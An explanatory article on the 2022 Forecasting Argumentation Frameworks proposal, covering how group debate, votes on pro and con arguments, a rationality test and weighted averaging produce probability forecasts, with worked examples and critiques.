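# Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks: the 2022 proposal by Irwin, Rago and Toni for structured debate about probabilities

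## The proposal and the ideas behind it

A Forecasting Argumentation Framework (FAF) is a formal procedure by which a group of people or computer programs debates the probability of a future event and produces a single forecast. Members argue that a proposed probability is too high or too low, vote on the reasons given, and then each make a forecast. The procedure blocks any forecast that contradicts the member's own votes and averages the rest. Irwin, Rago and Toni, three computer scientists at Imperial College London, published the idea twice in 2022. *Argumentative Forecasting* outlines it in a three-page extended abstract for AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents that met online in May. *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* contains the definitions, some short proofs and an experiment. They posted this longer paper as a preprint the same month, and it appeared that summer in the proceedings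 of KR 2022, a conference on knowledge representation and reasoning in Haifa.

The proposal combines the psychology of forecasting with computational argumentation, a branch of artificial intelligence that represents a debate as a graph and calculates how well each argument stands up. The two fields had previously had little to do with each other.

### Judgmental forecasting and the Brier score

Judgmental forecasting means using judgment, not a statistical model alone, to estimate the probability of future events. People rely on it when data are scarce. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this by comparing psychiatrists with intelligence analysts. A model of psychiatric patients can learn from thousands of cases, but the Syrian civil war happened once, and earlier civil wars resemble it only loosely. Unaided judgment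 has an uneven record on such questions. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes about 29,000 predictions that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected from 284 experts for a 2005 book. The experts had trouble beating even simple statistical models.

Comparing forecasters requires a score, and most of this literature uses the Brier score: the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, where an outcome $O_t$ counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For $N$ forecasts $F_1, \dots, F_N$,

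$$b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(F_t - O_t)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ if the event happens and $(0.8-0)^2 = 0.64$ if it doesn't. Someone who always forecasts 0.5 scores 0.25 every time, so 0.25 is a natural baseline for knowing nothing. Forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the probability is $p$ but reports $q$ should expect a score of $p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$. This equals $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, which is smallest when $q = p$.

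The FAF papers use the 0-to-1 scale above. Many of the psychologists' papers instead add the squared error on "yes" to the squared error on "no", so their scores for a yes/no question are double and run from 0 to 2.

### What the forecasting tournaments found

In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began a series of tournaments in which five university groups competed to predict world events. The Good Judgment Project, the team of Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. Irwin and colleagues drew many of their design goals from its results: people should state fine-grained probabilities, update them often and debate in groups. They also drew on older work that warned about groupthink, the tendency of a group's members to converge on one view and stop looking for reasons against it. The evidence for these recommendations varies considerably in strength.

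Teamwork has the firmest support, because the project tested it by random assignment. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) had some volunteers forecast alone, some forecast alone but see the crowd's forecasts, and some work in online teams of up to 25. In the first year, the teams did best and the people who forecast alone without seeing the crowd's forecasts did worst. In the second year, among volunteers without training in probability, scores on the 0-to-2 scale for forecasts made in a question's last week averaged 0.26 for individuals and 0.16 for team members. Team members were already ahead in the first week (0.38 against 0.46). Those who commented more were also somewhat more accurate, though the correlations were weak, at around 0.2. Teams had the advantage in all four years of the tournament, according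 to the later review by Mellers and colleagues.

It is less clear how much of this was due to debate. Team members also shared news articles, kept each other motivated, and had extra instruction in explaining their forecasts and criticising other people's constructively, and the experiment compared all of this together with working alone. None of the conditions involved a formal graph of arguments, so the idea that teams do better when they argue in a prescribed structure is a reasonable hypothesis that the experiment did not test. Tetlock and colleagues put the gain from teams and prediction markets at roughly 10% over working alone, and the gain from better statistical pooling at a further 35% over a plain average.

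The case for frequent updating rests on a correlation. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, followed 743 forecasters over 199 questions and looked for traits and habits that correlated with low Brier scores. The number of forecasts a person made per question had the strongest correlation, at −0.49 (negative because low scores are good). The correlation was −0.30 for being on a team and only −0.10 for a test of open-minded thinking. But people who return to a question later know more by then, and people who return often probably care more. When the researchers looked only at each person's first forecast, the link with updating vanished, as they had expected. The habit is probably still worth encouraging, because Tetlock and colleagues report that forecasters erred more by underreacting to new information than by overreacting.

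Friedman, Baker and colleagues directly tested the value of fine-grained probabilities in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), which Irwin and colleagues do not cite. They took 888,328 forecasts from the same project, rounded them to coarser scales and measured how much the Brier scores worsened. Rounding to three levels, like the "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence of intelligence reports, turned every forecast above 67% into 83.3% and made the average score 11.8% worse. Rounding to two levels made it 31.4% worse, but rounding to seven equal levels made it only 1.9% worse, so ordinary forecasters get most of the benefit from having several grades, and much finer grades add little. "Superforecasters", the top 2% of each year's participants, lost more from rounding to seven levels. Their scores worsened by 40% on average and by 10% at the median.

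Debate also carries a risk of groupthink. When forecasters work separately, their errors partly cancel in the average, but forecasters who talk to each other may all make the same error. Mellers and colleagues list the ways this happens, including herding towards a visible number and failing to bring up information that only one member has. Members of a FAF can argue that a proposed probability should go up or down, but not that it is just right, though they may still forecast the proposed number. Irwin and colleagues left out that third kind of argument because they feared a group would gather around it, a hypothesis they do not test.

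The Good Judgment researchers had expected training to reduce people's biases and teams to prevent groupthink. Mellers and colleagues later reported that more than half of the accuracy gains came from less noise, or random scatter in the forecasts. A FAF aims to catch irrational forecasts. If most of the available improvement lies in reducing scatter, such a check could raise accuracy by moving stray forecasts closer to the rest, whether or not those forecasts were irrational.

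### From attack graphs to numerical strengths

An argumentation framework is a graph whose nodes are arguments and whose links show how the arguments affect one another. The standard starting point is a 1995 paper by Phan Minh Dung, in which the only link is attack and the content of the arguments is ignored. Suppose argument A is that the Japanese government will give in to public pressure and cancel the Olympics. Argument B, that the poll showing this pressure is unreliable, attacks A. If nothing attacks B, then B is accepted and A is rejected. If argument C, that three other polls found the same pressure, then attacks B, B is rejected and A is accepted again.

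This is a simple way to work out which arguments survive a debate, but an attack graph has no link for support. It can't show, for example, that someone who points out that the pollster has been wrong before is backing up B. It also can't record that one argument is slightly better than another. Bipolar frameworks add a link for support. Quantitative Argumentation Debate (QuAD) frameworks, which Pietro Baroni, Toni and three colleagues introduced in 2015 for engineering design decisions, also give each argument a base score. This number from 0 to 1 measures how good the argument is before anyone considers its attackers and supporters. A QuAD graph contains answers to a question, pro arguments and con arguments, and it has no loops.

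An argument's strength is its base score adjusted for its attackers and supporters. FAFs calculate strengths with the DF-QuAD algorithm, from the 2016 paper *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* by Rago, Toni and colleagues. The calculation starts with the arguments that nobody has replied to, whose strength equals their base score, and works upwards, with two steps at each argument.

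It first pools the cons into one number $v^-$ and the pros into another, $v^+$. Two strengths $v_1$ and $v_2$ combine as

$$f(v_1, v_2) = v_1 + v_2 - v_1 v_2,$$

and any further strengths join in the same way, one at a time. An empty side counts as 0. The pooled number never exceeds 1, and each new argument closes part of the remaining distance to 1.

The algorithm then moves the base score $v^0$ towards 0 or 1, depending on which side is stronger:

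$$c(v^0, v^-, v^+) = \begin{cases} v^0 - v^0\,|v^+ - v^-| & \text{if } v^- \ge v^+ \\ v^0 + (1 - v^0)\,|v^+ - v^-| & \text{if } v^- < v^+ \end{cases}$$

Suppose an argument has a base score of 0.5, one con of strength 0.6 and one pro of strength 0.2. The con is stronger by 0.4, so the argument's strength is $0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.3$. If the two strengths were swapped, it would be 0.7. If the pro and con were equally strong, the argument would keep its base score.

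The pooling step treats every argument as a separate consideration, so repeating an argument changes the result. If somebody enters the same con again in different words, again at strength 0.6, the cons pool to 0.84 and the argument they attack drops from 0.3 to 0.18. (This follows from the formula; Irwin and colleagues do not make this point.) The algorithm ignores the content of arguments, so only the participants can keep duplicates out.

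### Why a new framework

Before 2022, researchers had combined argumentation with probability in two main ways. In the "constellation" approach, probabilities express doubt about whether a given argument or attack belongs in the graph. In the "epistemic" approach, they express how strongly someone believes an argument. Either way, the probability is attached to an argument. Irwin and colleagues object that forecasters need to argue about a probability, and that these approaches do not let them. For example, a person might believe to degree 0.7 that the organisers will ignore public opinion, but have no way to argue that a 75% chance of cancellation is too high.

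Plain pro and con arguments do not show which way a forecast should change. Someone who thinks the chance is 60% and someone who thinks it is 95% would both argue against "there is a 75% chance", but they want opposite corrections. The main novelty of FAFs is therefore a separate class of arguments for each direction. Irwin and colleagues also justify the framework on the grounds that forecasts become outdated, and that forecasters are prone to bias and mix figures with qualitative considerations.

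This complaint seems basically right. An epistemic graph might include the event itself as a node, so that belief in that node is the forecast, but this would still not give people a proposed probability to call too high or too low. However, the complaint is based only on what the older formalisms can express, and the paper's experiment does not compare FAFs with any of them.

### The cycle in outline

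The running example is the question "Will the Tokyo 2020 Summer Olympics be cancelled/postponed to another year?" The group starts with an agreed forecast (0.15 in the example), perhaps based on historical data, and a time limit (14 days).

A member then opens a debate, which the paper calls an update framework, by making a proposal, which consists of a new probability and any evidence for it. In the example, a member cites a poll in which 80% of the Japanese public want the Games cancelled, and proposes 75%. (The version in the AAMAS abstract proposes 72%.) Other members respond with amendment arguments, which specify only whether the proposed number should go up or down. Two are for a decrease, on the grounds that the organisers will ignore the public and that the poll is unreliable. A third is for an increase, on the grounds that opposition parties will use the poll to press for cancellation.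 Members can add pro and con arguments beneath these. For example, the pollster's record of failure on Japanese issues supports the claim that the poll is unreliable.

Members vote only on the pro and con arguments, giving each a number from 0 to 1. The framework keeps no record of who contributed which argument, so a member can argue both sides before taking a position by voting. Each member then enters a forecast. The procedure uses the member's votes to calculate which way they lean and how strongly, and blocks a forecast that is inconsistent with that leaning. Once everyone has a forecast that passes, the procedure averages them, giving more weight to members who have been more accurate in the past, and the average replaces 0.15 as the group forecast. Somebody can then propose another revision. Only one debate is open at a time, so that the whole group considers the same proposal. In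 the example, the group has reached its third debate after four days.

The formal definition of a FAF does not quite fit this account. It sets the probability in the first proposal equal to the starting forecast, and the probability in each later proposal equal to the previous group forecast. Under this definition, the first proposal would have to be 15%, and nobody could have proposed 75%. Irwin and colleagues do not comment on this mismatch with their own example. Members can propose new numbers in their informal description and on Arg&Forecast, the prototype website they built, so the formal definition is probably too narrow.

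The organisers postponed the Games in March 2020. Given that outcome, a forecast of 0.15 scores 0.7225 and a forecast of 0.75 scores 0.0625.

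## How votes on arguments limit what a forecaster may predict

In the Olympics debate, a member who wants to forecast well below the proposed 75% must cast votes that support a lower forecast. The structure of the debate determines what the member can vote on, and a formula converts those votes into a range of permitted forecasts.

### The debate tree and its rules

Irwin and colleagues draw each debate as a tree, with the proposal at the root, the amendments attached to it, and pro and con arguments beneath them to any depth. Forecasters can use an amendment to dispute either the proposed number or the evidence for it. They can argue that the poll is unreliable, or accept the poll but dispute what follows from it by arguing that the organisers will ignore the public. The framework treats both arguments alike. Irwin and colleagues chose this loose structure because forecasters argue in many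 ways and may know nothing about argumentation theory.

Each argument has only one place in the tree. One con in the example is that the Japanese government might use its legislative or immigration powers to block the Games. This counts against the claim that the organisers will press ahead, but it is also a reason to raise the forecast. Someone who wants it to count as both has to enter it twice. In *ArguCast* (2023), which describes a successor to FAFs, Gorur, Rago and Toni criticise this restriction because it leads to repetition.

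The framework is based mainly on an opinion-polling method from Rago and Toni's *Quantitative Argumentation Debates with Votes for Opinion Polling* (2017), which also let people vote on the answers under debate. But Irwin and colleagues banned voting on amendments to prevent off-the-cuff judgements, so a member who thinks 75% is too high has to show it by rating the reasons.

Because the tree doesn't record who wrote each argument, nobody can check whether people vote for their own. Gorur and colleagues suggest recording authorship for roughly that purpose, to model confirmation bias. The tree also has no amendment for saying that the proposed number is just right, partly because Irwin and colleagues worry about groupthink and partly because they assume that new information always calls for some change to the number, however small.

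### From votes to a confidence score

The procedure evaluates each member separately, on a copy of the tree that contains only that member's votes. A member's vote on a pro or con argument becomes that argument's base score. Every amendment has a base score of 0.5, because Irwin and colleagues thought a member's own opening estimate would be prone to bias. The DF-QuAD algorithm then calculates the strength of each amendment from the arguments beneath it.

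Call the strengths of the increase arguments $u_1, \dots, u_m$ and those of the decrease arguments $d_1, \dots, d_n$. The member's confidence score is the mean strength of the increase arguments minus the mean strength of the decrease arguments:

$$C = \frac{u_1 + \dots + u_m}{m} - \frac{d_1 + \dots + d_n}{n}.$$

A side with no arguments counts as 0. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a negative score means the member's votes favour a lower forecast.

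Take a member called Alice and the paper's own tree, with a proposal of 0.75. The paper does not list a full set of votes, so these are invented:

| Amendment | Alice's votes on the arguments beneath it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Decrease: the organisers will ignore the public | Con, they will not risk mass deaths: 0.2. Con, the government may block the Games: 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Decrease: the poll is unreliable | Pro, the pollster has a record of failure: 0.8 | 0.9 |
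| Increase: opposition parties will use the poll | Con, the government is popular enough to resist: 0.9. Pro, anti-government feeling is rising on Twitter: 0.3 | 0.2 |

The two cons in the first row pool to $0.2 + 0.5 - 0.1 = 0.6$, which reduces the amendment from 0.5 to $0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.2$. In the second row, the pro raises the amendment to $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.9$. In the third, the con outweighs the pro by 0.6, so the strength is again 0.2. Alice's confidence score is therefore

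$$C = 0.2 - \frac{0.2 + 0.9}{2} = -0.35.$$

### The rationality test

Write $P$ for the proposed probability and $F$ for the member's forecast. The forecast is rational, in the paper's sense, if it meets three conditions:

- if $C < 0$, then $F < P$;
- if $C > 0$, then $F > P$;
- $|F - P| / P \le |C|$.

The first two make the forecast move in the direction of the votes. The third limits the size of the move, as a fraction of the proposed number, to the size of the confidence score. Alice has to go down, by at most 35% of 0.75, so she may forecast anything from 0.4875 up to but not including 0.75. (In the paper, Alice's score is −0.5, so she could go down to 0.375.)

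The move has no minimum size, but it cannot be zero. Irwin and colleagues argue that a tiny increase can be reasonable, because someone may find the case for a higher number convincing and still think the issue matters little to the question.

If Alice enters 0.3, the website blocks the forecast and shows her a message. She can change her forecast, change her votes, or add new arguments and vote on them. The last option comes from Rago and Toni's polling method, in which an inconsistency may mean that the debate lacks an argument. Their example is a voter who opposes leaving the European Union, agrees that its immigration policies are bad for Britain, and rejects the claim that staying is good for the economy. This person looks inconsistent, but may believe that membership is good for world peace. The poll did not mention that reason, so asking for it is more useful than throwing out the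 answer.

The second option weakens the test considerably, because Alice can adjust her votes until the 0.3 she wants passes. Her votes then agree with her forecast, but they may no longer describe what she thinks of the arguments.

When someone adds an argument, all members have to vote on it, including those whose forecasts have already passed, and the new votes can make an accepted forecast irrational. The debate closes when nobody is changing the tree and every forecast passes, or when time runs out. Rago and Toni showed that revisions in their polling method must eventually stop if each voter changes their vote on any argument at most once. FAFs have no such restriction, so the time limit may have to end the debate. Irwin and colleagues do not say what happens to a member whose forecast is still blocked at that point.

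### The wording of the question changes the limit

Trying other numbers in these definitions reveals several problems that Irwin and colleagues do not discuss. The most serious is in the third condition, which treats every change as a fraction of the proposed probability. If the proposal is 0.05, a member with the highest possible confidence, +1, may at most double it, so nobody can forecast above 0.10. But if the proposal is 0.95, a member with a confidence of −1 may lower it to 0.

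The permitted forecasts therefore depend on the question's wording. Suppose a group debates whether the Games will be cancelled, the proposal is 5%, and one member thinks the chance is 50%. No set of votes would allow that member to forecast 50%. If the question is instead "Will the Games go ahead as planned?", the proposal becomes 95%, the member's belief is still 50%, and a confidence score of about −0.47 is enough to allow the forecast.

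The restriction matters most for unlikely events, where a single piece of news can justify a large revision. Suppose the 5% proposal has one amendment, an increase argument, and the only argument beneath it is that the organisers have already privately decided to cancel. A member who thinks this is 40% likely and votes 0.4 gets a confidence score of +0.7. The member can then forecast at most 8.5%, even though the chance of cancellation should be about 40% or more.

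When the proposal is high, the limit hardly restricts increases. If the proposal is 0.95, a confidence of only +0.053 is enough to permit a forecast of 1. The definitions also fail at the endpoints. A proposal of 0 requires dividing by zero, and a proposal of 1 leaves a member with positive confidence no permitted forecast, since the forecast would have to be above 1.

A fairly obvious repair would be for the rationality test to scale a rise by the distance to 1 and a fall by the distance to 0, as DF-QuAD already does. A member could then go up by at most $C(1-P)$ and down by at most $|C|P$. From 0.05, a confidence of +0.5 would permit forecasts up to 0.525. On the reworded question, −0.5 would permit forecasts down to 0.475, which is the same limit because 0.475 = 1 − 0.525. Alice's range would not change, because she is moving down.

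### Unanswered arguments and neutral votes

An amendment has a strength of 0.5 before anybody replies to it. If the first contribution to a debate is an increase argument, every member therefore has a confidence of +0.5 without having voted on anything, and nobody may forecast at or below the proposed number. Irwin and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that the group forecast can't fall below the proposal when there are only increase arguments. They consider this a desirable kind of balance, since a change in the forecast should reflect an imbalance in the arguments.

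A member who rejects the increase argument is still constrained by it. Suppose someone attaches a strong con argument to it and the member votes 0.9 on that con. The amendment's score falls to 0.05, the confidence score is +0.05, and the member must still raise the forecast. Even a vote of 1 only brings the confidence score to 0, at which the member may forecast only the proposed number. To let the member go lower, somebody must add a decrease argument. That is easy in an active debate, and a member who has to raise the forecast can raise it by just a thousandth, but in a quiet debate the direction may depend on who happened to add an argument.

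An unanswered amendment added partway through a debate can also rule out a forecast that was previously allowed. If someone adds a second increase argument to Alice's tree and nobody replies to it, her average for that side rises from 0.2 to 0.35. Her confidence shrinks in magnitude to −0.20, and her lowest permitted forecast rises from 0.4875 to 0.60. A forecast of 0.5 that had already passed would now fail, and she could vote against the new argument only after writing a con for it.

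Averaging also means that a weak argument for raising the forecast can force a member to lower it. Suppose a member's votes give one increase argument a strength of 0.9 and one decrease argument a strength of 0.7, for a confidence score of 0.2. Someone then adds an increase argument that the member's votes put at 0.3. The increase side now averages 0.6, so the confidence score falls to −0.1 and the member has to lower the forecast. This cannot happen further down the tree, because DF-QuAD pools arguments, and Rago and Toni list it as a property of their method that stronger support never reduces an argument's strength. An advantage of the mean is that a side can't win by number of amendments alone. Three unanswered increase arguments average 0.5, but they would pool to 0.875. Irwin and colleagues do not say whether this is why they chose the mean.

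The definition requires a vote on every pro and con argument, even from members who have no opinion. A vote of 0.5 gives an argument half of its possible force, so it isn't neutral, although the paper's main experiment used it as the default for arguments a person had not mentioned. If Alice votes 0.5 on all five arguments in the Olympics tree because she has no opinion on them, the amendments have strengths of 0.125, 0.75 and 0.5, and her confidence is +0.0625. She must then forecast above 0.75 and no higher than about 0.797. Only a vote of 0 has no effect, but members also vote 0 to reject an argument, so a 0 can mean either "I don't know" or "this is false".

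ArguCast made voting optional but kept 0.5 as the score for a missing vote. Gorur, Rago and Toni (2025) criticise this default in *Argumentatively Coherent Judgmental Forecasting* because one attacking argument on which a forecaster has no opinion can lower the forecast argument's strength from 0.5 to 0.25. In an extreme case, a forecaster agrees with a single attacker and has no view on more than fifty supporters, yet the supporters cancel the attacker completely. Their revised version sets the base score to 0 when the forecaster is unsure or has not voted. Agreement and disagreement both give 0.5, but disagreement reverses the argument's effect, so rejecting an attack counts as support. The same change would probably work in a FAF, though nobody seems to have tried it.

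A forecaster also can't use a vote to say that an argument is true but irrelevant. Alice may be sure that anti-government feeling is rising on Twitter but think it has no bearing on the opposition's chances. She has to either give a low vote to a claim she believes or let it count. Rago and Toni acknowledged this gap in 2017, and Gorur and colleagues proposed votes on the links between arguments as future work.

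### Which number the debate starts from

The mismatch between the formal definition and the Olympics example, where someone proposes 0.75 against a current forecast of 0.15, affects how tightly the rationality test restricts forecasts. Under the formal definition, each debate is about the last group forecast. If nobody offers an amendment, all members must repeat that forecast, which seems right. The assumption that new information always calls for a change also makes some sense, since the forecast under debate predates the information. But a low forecast can rise only slowly. From 0.15, a group with the highest possible confidence could reach 0.30 in one debate and 0.60 in the next, and would need a third to reach 0.75. With a confidence of +0.5 in every debate, it would need four.

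If members can propose new numbers, as on the website, a group can react to news at once. But this gives power to whoever makes the proposal. If nobody adds an amendment, everyone has to forecast 0.75, and the group forecast jumps from 0.15 to 0.75 without an argument or a vote. Defending the old forecast is much harder than accepting the new one. A member who thinks 0.15 was right has to justify an 80% reduction, which requires a confidence score of −0.8 or lower. With Alice's view of the increase argument, both decrease arguments would need a strength of exactly 1.

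This reading also weakens the case for leaving out "just right" arguments, because the proposer has already taken the poll into account in arriving at 75%, and may have done so correctly. In a footnote, Irwin and colleagues say that members may still adopt the proposed number as their own forecast. Their definition allows this only when the confidence score is exactly 0, because the first two conditions use strict inequalities. This does little practical harm, since Alice can enter 0.749, and changing $<$ to $\le$ and $>$ to $\ge$ would fix it.

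### How strict the test should be

Irwin and colleagues defend the test by saying it "informs but does not wholly dictate" what members forecast. Alice, for example, can choose any forecast within a range more than 26 percentage points wide. The researchers also planned to add parameters to adjust the test's strictness, and suggested giving members with good track records more leeway. Some adjustment seems necessary, because the test blocked 82% of the forecasts in their main experiment.

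A looser setting would help with smaller problems, such as the ban on repeating the proposed number, but it would not stop a weak argument from reversing someone's confidence score. Nor would it solve a more basic problem, which is that an argument's strength measures how well it stands up to replies, while a forecast also depends on how much the argument matters. Suppose a member is equally convinced that a small street protest will take place and that the organisers have signed a binding agreement to hold the Games. If this gives an increase argument and a decrease argument the same strength, the confidence score is 0 and the member must forecast the proposed number. When Irwin and colleagues explain why there is no minimum move, they accept that a convincing argument can have little impact. By the same reasoning, a moderately convincing argument can have a large impact, but the upper limit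 on moves does not allow for this.

ArguCast has no such limit. It checks only that a forecast falls on the same side of 0.5 as the member's reasoning, with a small tolerance when the reasoning is evenly balanced. The 2025 version replaces 0.5 with adjustable thresholds.

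## How individual forecasts become a group forecast

Members' past Brier scores determine how much each forecast counts in the group's average.

### The weighted average

If member $i$ forecasts $F_i$ and has a past Brier score of $b_i$, that member's weight is $w_i = 1 - b_i$. The group forecast for $n$ members is

$$F^g = \frac{w_1F_1 + \dots + w_nF_n}{w_1 + \dots + w_n}.$$

Suppose Alice, Bob and Charlie forecast 0.55, 0.60 and 0.80, and their Brier scores are 0.10, 0.25 and 0.40. Their weights are 0.90, 0.75 and 0.60, so

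$$F^g = \frac{0.495 + 0.45 + 0.48}{2.25} = 0.633.$$

The plain mean is 0.65, so weighting by three very different records changes the result by less than two percentage points. Someone who answers 50% to every question has a Brier score of 0.25 and therefore a weight of 0.75, only a quarter less than a perfect forecaster's weight of 1. Weighting members by $1/b_i$ instead would make Alice count four times as much as Charlie and give a group forecast of 0.60.

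The weights differ sharply between members only when their records are too short to trust. If a member gives one event a 90% chance and it doesn't happen, the member scores 0.81 and their weight drops to 0.19, although even a well-calibrated forecaster will be wrong on one in ten such forecasts. Irwin and colleagues suggest using the plain mean until there is enough data, which seems wise, but they also allow the weights to start after a single debate. The weights also partly reflect how hard the questions are. A member who joins only debates about near-certain events will have a better score than an equally skilled member who takes on toss-ups. The researchers could not test the weighting because they had no past records for the people in their dataset.

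The Brier score of a plain average is never worse than the average of the individual scores, as *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a forecasting system built from language models, explains. If the Games are postponed, Alice, Bob and Charlie score 0.134 on average, while their mean forecast of 0.65 scores 0.1225. The difference equals the variance of the three forecasts, so it would be the same if the Games went ahead. The rationality test could therefore help individual members more than the group. If stray forecasts lie on both sides of the average, moving them closer to it improves the members' average score but leaves the average forecast roughly where it was.

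### Pushing the average towards 0 or 1

A weighted mean always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts, which is a drawback when members know different things. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is initially equally likely. An expert who sees one flip come up heads should put the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3. That is also the right group forecast if two experts saw the same flip. If they saw different flips that both came up heads, the group has evidence of two heads and should forecast 3/4, but any weighted mean of their forecasts is still 2/3.

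Many forecasting researchers therefore push the average away from 0.5, a step they call extremizing. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that, in its model, a small push is more likely to improve the forecast than to worsen it, though it can do either. (The proof is about a transformed average, not the plain mean.)

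Irwin and colleagues reply that their average is more intuitive and that argument has already dealt with much of the inaccuracy in the forecasts. This answers only part of the case for extremizing. Blocking bad forecasts reduces error, but in the coin example the average is too low even though neither expert makes an error. A better defence would be that debate spreads evidence. If the experts tell each other what they saw, both will say 3/4, the average will be right, and extremizing will overshoot. Since a FAF makes everyone vote on every pro and con argument, it should spread evidence fairly well if members enter what they know.

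Recent experiments give this defence some indirect support, though they tested language models rather than people debating in a FAF. In *AIA Forecaster*, a "supervisor" model that worked through disagreements between forecasts did substantially better than a simple mean. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that extremizing averaged model forecasts by a fixed amount made them slightly worse, raising the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.154.

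ArguCast's designers went the other way. Their formula converts each forecast to odds, $F_i/(1-F_i)$, takes the geometric mean, and raises it to a power $\alpha$ before converting back. Leaving past accuracy aside,

$$o = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{F_i}{1-F_i}\right)^{\alpha/n}, \qquad F^g = \frac{o}{1+o}.$$

Gorur and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 2.5 for simplicity and note that it could be estimated from data. For the same three forecasts, the choice of method matters far more than the FAF weights do:

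| Method | Group forecast |
|---|---|
| FAF weighted mean | 0.633 |
| Plain mean | 0.650 |
| Geometric mean of odds, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.660 |
| Geometric mean of odds, $\alpha = 2.5$ | 0.840 |

The last figure is higher than every individual forecast. It has a better expected Brier score than 0.633 only if the true chance is above about 74%. A value of 2.5 is probably too strong for a group that has just shared its evidence in a debate.

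Averaging odds also lets one member who is certain override everyone else. A single forecast of exactly 0 makes the product 0, unless someone else forecasts 1, which leaves it undefined. The slider on the ArguCast website allows both values. The formula also accounts for past accuracy, apparently by multiplying each member's odds by a factor that grows as their Brier score falls. If so, a better record for a member who forecasts 10% would raise the group forecast. Using the record as an exponent on the odds instead would avoid this.

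### What the five propositions guarantee

Irwin and colleagues prove five propositions about the FAF average. The first three link changes in the forecast to the arguments:

1. If nobody offers an amendment, the group forecast equals the proposed probability.
2. If all the amendments are increase arguments, the group forecast cannot fall below the proposal. If they are all decrease arguments, it cannot rise above it.
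3. If the group forecast is below the proposal, somebody has made a decrease argument. If it is above, somebody has made an increase argument.

The third requirement follows from the first two, because without a decrease argument there are either no amendments or only increase arguments, and in both cases the forecast can't go down. All three requirements concern only the direction of a move. Someone must have argued for the move, but the argument doesn't have to be good, and the move doesn't have to be in proportion to it.

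The other two propositions concern members with the worst possible record, a Brier score of 1, who get no weight. If only one member has a better score, that member's forecast becomes the group forecast. The researchers call this dictatorship. If several members have better scores, the group forecast depends only on their forecasts, which the researchers call pure oligarchy. A better past score doesn't guarantee a better next forecast, so the researchers go too far when they call both properties desirable because they "guarantee higher accuracy". In their own example of dictatorship, Alice has a Brier score of 0.5 and the other two members have scores of 1, so her forecast becomes the group's even though her score is twice as bad as that of someone who always says 50%.

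These cases will almost never arise, because a Brier score of 1 requires a member to have been completely certain and wrong every time. A single wrong forecast at 99% scores 0.9801, which still leaves the member a little weight.

If everyone has a score of 1, all the weights are zero and the definition sets the group forecast to 0. Irwin and colleagues do not mention that this contradicts their first three propositions. For example, if the proposal is 0.75 and nobody offers an amendment, all members forecast 0.75. The first proposition then requires a group forecast of 0.75, but the rule returns 0. If there are only increase arguments, the forecast also drops to 0, which violates the second and third propositions. Under the formal definition of a FAF, the next debate would then start from 0, where the rationality test is undefined. This could happen in a group of a few beginners who had each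 made one overconfident forecast. Using the plain mean in such cases would fix the problem.

### Questions with more than two answers

A FAF can handle only yes/no questions. For a question like "Who will win the next UK election?", a group could run one FAF per party, but nothing would make the probabilities add up to 100%, and members would have to re-enter an argument for every party it affected. If ten candidates each started at 10%, the limit on upward moves would also prevent anyone from forecasting more than 20% for any of them in a debate about that starting figure.

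ArguCast has a separate forecasting argument for each possible answer, and any other argument can attack or support several of them. For example, a member could enter news of a player's injury once and use it to count against one basketball team and in favour of its rival. Arguments can also bear on more than one question. Members may skip votes and forecasts.

ArguCast's definitions also require each member's votes to be consistent. If a member agrees with an argument, their votes must not give its attackers more combined strength than its supporters, and the reverse holds if they disagree. Gorur and colleagues give the example of a question about whether large language models will reach artificial general intelligence before 2030. One member agrees that new abilities have emerged as models have grown, but has not voted on a reply that cites a paper questioning whether those abilities are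 real. A missing vote counts as 0.5 and nothing supports the first argument, so the member fails the check and has to deal with the reply or add a supporting reason. The check is a good way to make people face objections, but it depends on the 0.5 default, which the 2025 version dropped. If a missing vote counted as 0, the member could ignore the reply and still pass.

The 2023 definitions only partly solve the problem of questions with several possible answers. They do not require a member's probabilities for competing answers to sum to 1, and they test forecasts against votes using a fixed threshold of 0.5. A member whose votes favour two of eight teams would therefore have to give each of them more than a 50% chance of the title. The adjustable thresholds in the 2025 version can avoid this. For example, Gorur and colleagues suggest a threshold of 0.2 for a tennis player's chance of winning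 a tournament.

Most of this had not been implemented in 2023. The website accepted only yes/no questions and tied each argument to one question. It did not filter out irrational forecasts or average the rest, so the group forecast on the screen never changed.

### Collaboration and explanation

Irwin and colleagues describe FAFs as in the spirit of deliberative democracy. Members build the tree together but vote and forecast separately, so nobody has to persuade anyone else or compromise. The procedure never combines their votes, so it does not calculate how strong the group as a whole finds an argument.

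A FAF keeps the discussion but calculates the group forecast arithmetically. This is sensible, because the ArguCast paper cites earlier research in which averaging was more likely to produce accurate forecasts than discussion aimed at consensus. ArguCast also hides members' votes and forecasts from one another, which should reduce herding. But members collaborate by sharing reasons, so how well the collaboration works depends on their willingness to write those reasons down.

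The group forecast is harder to explain, but a FAF records the arguments and each member's votes in detail, so anyone with access to the record can trace the final number back to individual members. In the example above, with a proposal of 0.75, Alice's forecast lowers the result by 0.08, Bob's lowers it by 0.05, and Charlie's raises it by about 0.013. These changes add up to the full drop from 0.75 to 0.633.

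Readers cannot trace the exact group forecast back to the recorded arguments. If every member voted exactly as Alice did in the worked example of the rationality test, with a confidence score of −0.35, the same tree and votes could accompany any group forecast from 0.4875 to just under 0.75. Readers could see from the tree and votes why the group lowered its forecast, but not why it chose 0.55 rather than 0.70.

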